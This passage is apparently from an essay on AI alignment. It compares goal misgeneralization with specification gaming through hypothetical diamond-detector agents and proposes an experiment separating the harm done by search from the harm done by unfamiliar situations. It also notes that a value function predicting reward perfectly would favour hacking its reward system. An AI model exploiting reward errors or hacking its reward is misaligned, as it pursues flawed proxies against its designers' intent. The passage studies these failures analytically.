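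Byrnes warns against treating them as two independent problems. *The technical alignment problem* describes a catch-22. If the value function predicts reward perfectly, it will rate very highly a plan to hack the reward system and set the reward to its maximum. If it doesn't predict reward perfectly, it is by definition misaligned with the reward. Byrnes concludes that designers should judge each update by whether it brings the agent's values closer to what the designers intend, even if the values then fit the reward less well.

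Alex Turner goes further and rejects a close fit as a goal. He criticizes the strategy of capturing what people want in a training objective, training an AI on it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. According to *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), the Center for Human-Compatible AI's short summary of his essay, he thinks every step involves an unnecessary difficulty or assumption.

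The two gaps could also cancel out. For example, a detector might accept glass while the agent has come to dislike glass for unrelated reasons. In his reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes calls this theoretically possible but unlikely unless someone can give a reason to expect it.

Byrnes contrasts misgeneralization with specification gaming, which differ in where the error comes from. Edge instantiation concerns how an agent arrives at a bad input, and a search can exploit an error from either source. In the glass example, the search exploited a mistake in what the agent had learned, while in the diamond dust example it exploited a mistake in the reward. Errors from either source can also do harm without a search, as the quartz machine shows. Similarly, if the detector started to count water droplets as diamonds, an agent that happened to rinse the tray each evening would earn more reward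 for wet trays and learn to rinse more often, without ever looking for a loophole.

The table compares the three main diamond examples.

| | Quartz machine | Diamond dust | Polished glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of failure | Misgeneralization alone | Edge instantiation alone | Both |
| Where the error comes from | In training, all diamonds were clear | The reward counts stones of any size | In training, only diamonds were bright |
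| What brings the agent to the bad input | The owners change the laboratory | The agent's search | The agent's search |
| Effect of more training on the same reward | Corrects the error if the agent tries both machines | None, because the values already match the reward | Corrects the error for each fake the agent tries |
| Effect of more search | None | Smaller stones, and more of them | A better chance of finding a fake |
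| Effect of a better reward | None, because the reward was already right | Corrects the error once the agent has learned the new reward | None, because the reward was already right |

How the examples group depends on the decision. Designers choosing how long to let a planner search should worry about both the dust and the glass. If they are choosing whether to keep training on the same reward, the glass belongs with the quartz machine, because more training can help with both but not with the dust.

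### A test that separates search from situation

An experiment could measure how much search and unfamiliar situations each contribute. The experimenters would train an agent, freeze its value function, and have it plan from a fixed set of familiar situations, comparing 10, 100, 1,000 or more candidate plans. They would judge the real outcomes by the intended goal. They would then hold the number of candidates fixed and change the situation so that features that had always occurred together in training, such as being clear and being a diamond, no longer occurred together.

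The experimenters would also need Bakshi and Bose's two controls, an exact simulator and a second planner with a perfect scorer, because some situations are harder for any planner.

If L is how far the agent falls short of the planner with the perfect scorer, the quantity of interest is

(L with hard search − L with light search, in new situations) − (the same difference in familiar situations).

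If the result is large and positive, search does more harm in new situations, as we would expect if it does harm by finding the learned values' errors about unfamiliar things. A result near zero means that the effects of search and new situations add up. A large loss in new situations under light search would be misgeneralization that does not depend on search.

A result near zero wouldn't rule out a single failure, because a hard search can reach unfamiliar outcomes even from a familiar start. The experimenters should also repeat the hard search using only candidates whose outcomes resemble the training data. If the harm disappears, it depended on unfamiliar outcomes. Finally, they could resume training the value function with the same reward on the planner's own choices. This should reduce the mistakes that came from learning, while those caused by the reward should stay or grow.

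*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) comes closest to this test because it varies both search and familiarity. A language model attempted competition problems by beam search, with a learned scorer choosing which partial solutions to continue. A problem counted as solved if at least one final solution was correct. The baseline drew the same number of complete solutions without a scorer. The training data covered all five difficulty levels for the familiar problems and left out the tested level for the unfamiliar ones. The table gives guided search's advantage over the baseline, in percentage points, with 1 and with 32 final solutions.

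| Scorer and level of difficulty | Familiar problems | Unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the final result, level 4 | +17.7 → −19.3 | +14.1 → −25.8 |
| Predicts the final result, level 5 | +7.0 → −23.9 | +1.2 → −32.8 |
| Judges each step, level 4 | +13.5 → −43.8 | +8.1 → −46.1 |
| Judges each step, level 5 | +2.5 → −37.8 | +5.0 → −39.1 |

Going from 1 solution to 32 lowered the advantage of guided search by 31 to 57 points. Unfamiliarity changed that drop by only 3 or 4 points, and in one of the four comparisons it made the drop smaller. The two effects are therefore nearly additive, with little sign that search does much more harm on unfamiliar problems.

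But this is weak evidence about planners. Leaving out one level of difficulty is a mild change, and it required Yu and colleagues to retrain both the scorer and the model that wrote the solutions. A negative number also doesn't mean that more search solved fewer problems, because results from independent solutions improve quickly as more are drawn, while a scorer can discard every correct line of reasoning early on. When Yu and colleagues kept the number of final solutions fixed and gave the scorer more candidates to choose from, the results didn't improve and sometimes got worse.

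Bakshi and Bose carried out the first half of the test well, with a fixed scorer and both controls. They also tried a stronger search method, which did better than their usual planner with the perfect scorer. With the learned scorer, however, its return on the plate task was only 68, compared with 436 for the usual planner's hard search, and it never succeeded. Their results also show that search and situation are hard to separate, because a robot that searches hard moves into different situations, and in nearly all the tasks where search did harm, the scorer ranked plans less accurately there. To separate the two, an experiment would have to return the agent to the same starting points and study one decision at a time.

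Changing the planner doesn't always change how much its plans are overvalued. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several kinds of planner that used the same learned models and values. With the shortest planning horizon, the predicted value of every planner's plans exceeded what the agent went on to receive, by an average of between 2.05 and 2.19 depending on the planner. Most of this overestimate probably came from training and little from the choice of planner, since the value function had been fitted to the upper end of the possible outcomes. But the paper didn't vary how hard each planner searched.

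*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) provides a useful model for the second half of the test. It tests trained agents on game levels where the intended goal and a likely substitute call for different behavior. It also tests them on levels where the two goals agree, which helps distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. In one game, a mouse collects keys to open chests. The levels that separate the two goals have at most three chests within reach, so a mouse that carries more than three keys probably values keys too much. As in CoinRun, the agents act without searching.

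None of these studies takes a single value function known to have misgeneralized and varies both the search and the situation. The CoinRun value function would be a good candidate, since it rates the end of a level highly whether or not the coin is there. Researchers could give it to a tree-search planner and add ways to change the level, so that the planner could find something other than the wall at the end.

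### How far one account goes

Misgeneralization and edge instantiation are largely the same failure in a planner that invents things. An agent that could design a quartz machine wouldn't have to wait for its owners to install one. Its search would create the new situation, and its value function would assign the wrong value to the result. Byrnes points out in his reply to Silver and Sutton that we should expect unfamiliar plans from an agent that can come up with innovative ones. The more an agent changes its own surroundings, the more often a failure of its learned values will also be a failure of its search.

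Treating every failure this way could still mislead designers. They might limit the agent's search and believe they had dealt with the problem, although an agent that compares only two machines can choose the wrong one. Or they might notice that the agent overrates some strange plan and keep training it until its values fit the reward. That works for the glass, but if the reward counts diamond dust, it produces an agent that pursues dust more reliably. Before choosing a remedy, designers need to know whether the error came from the reward or from learning, and they can't tell that from how strange the plan is.
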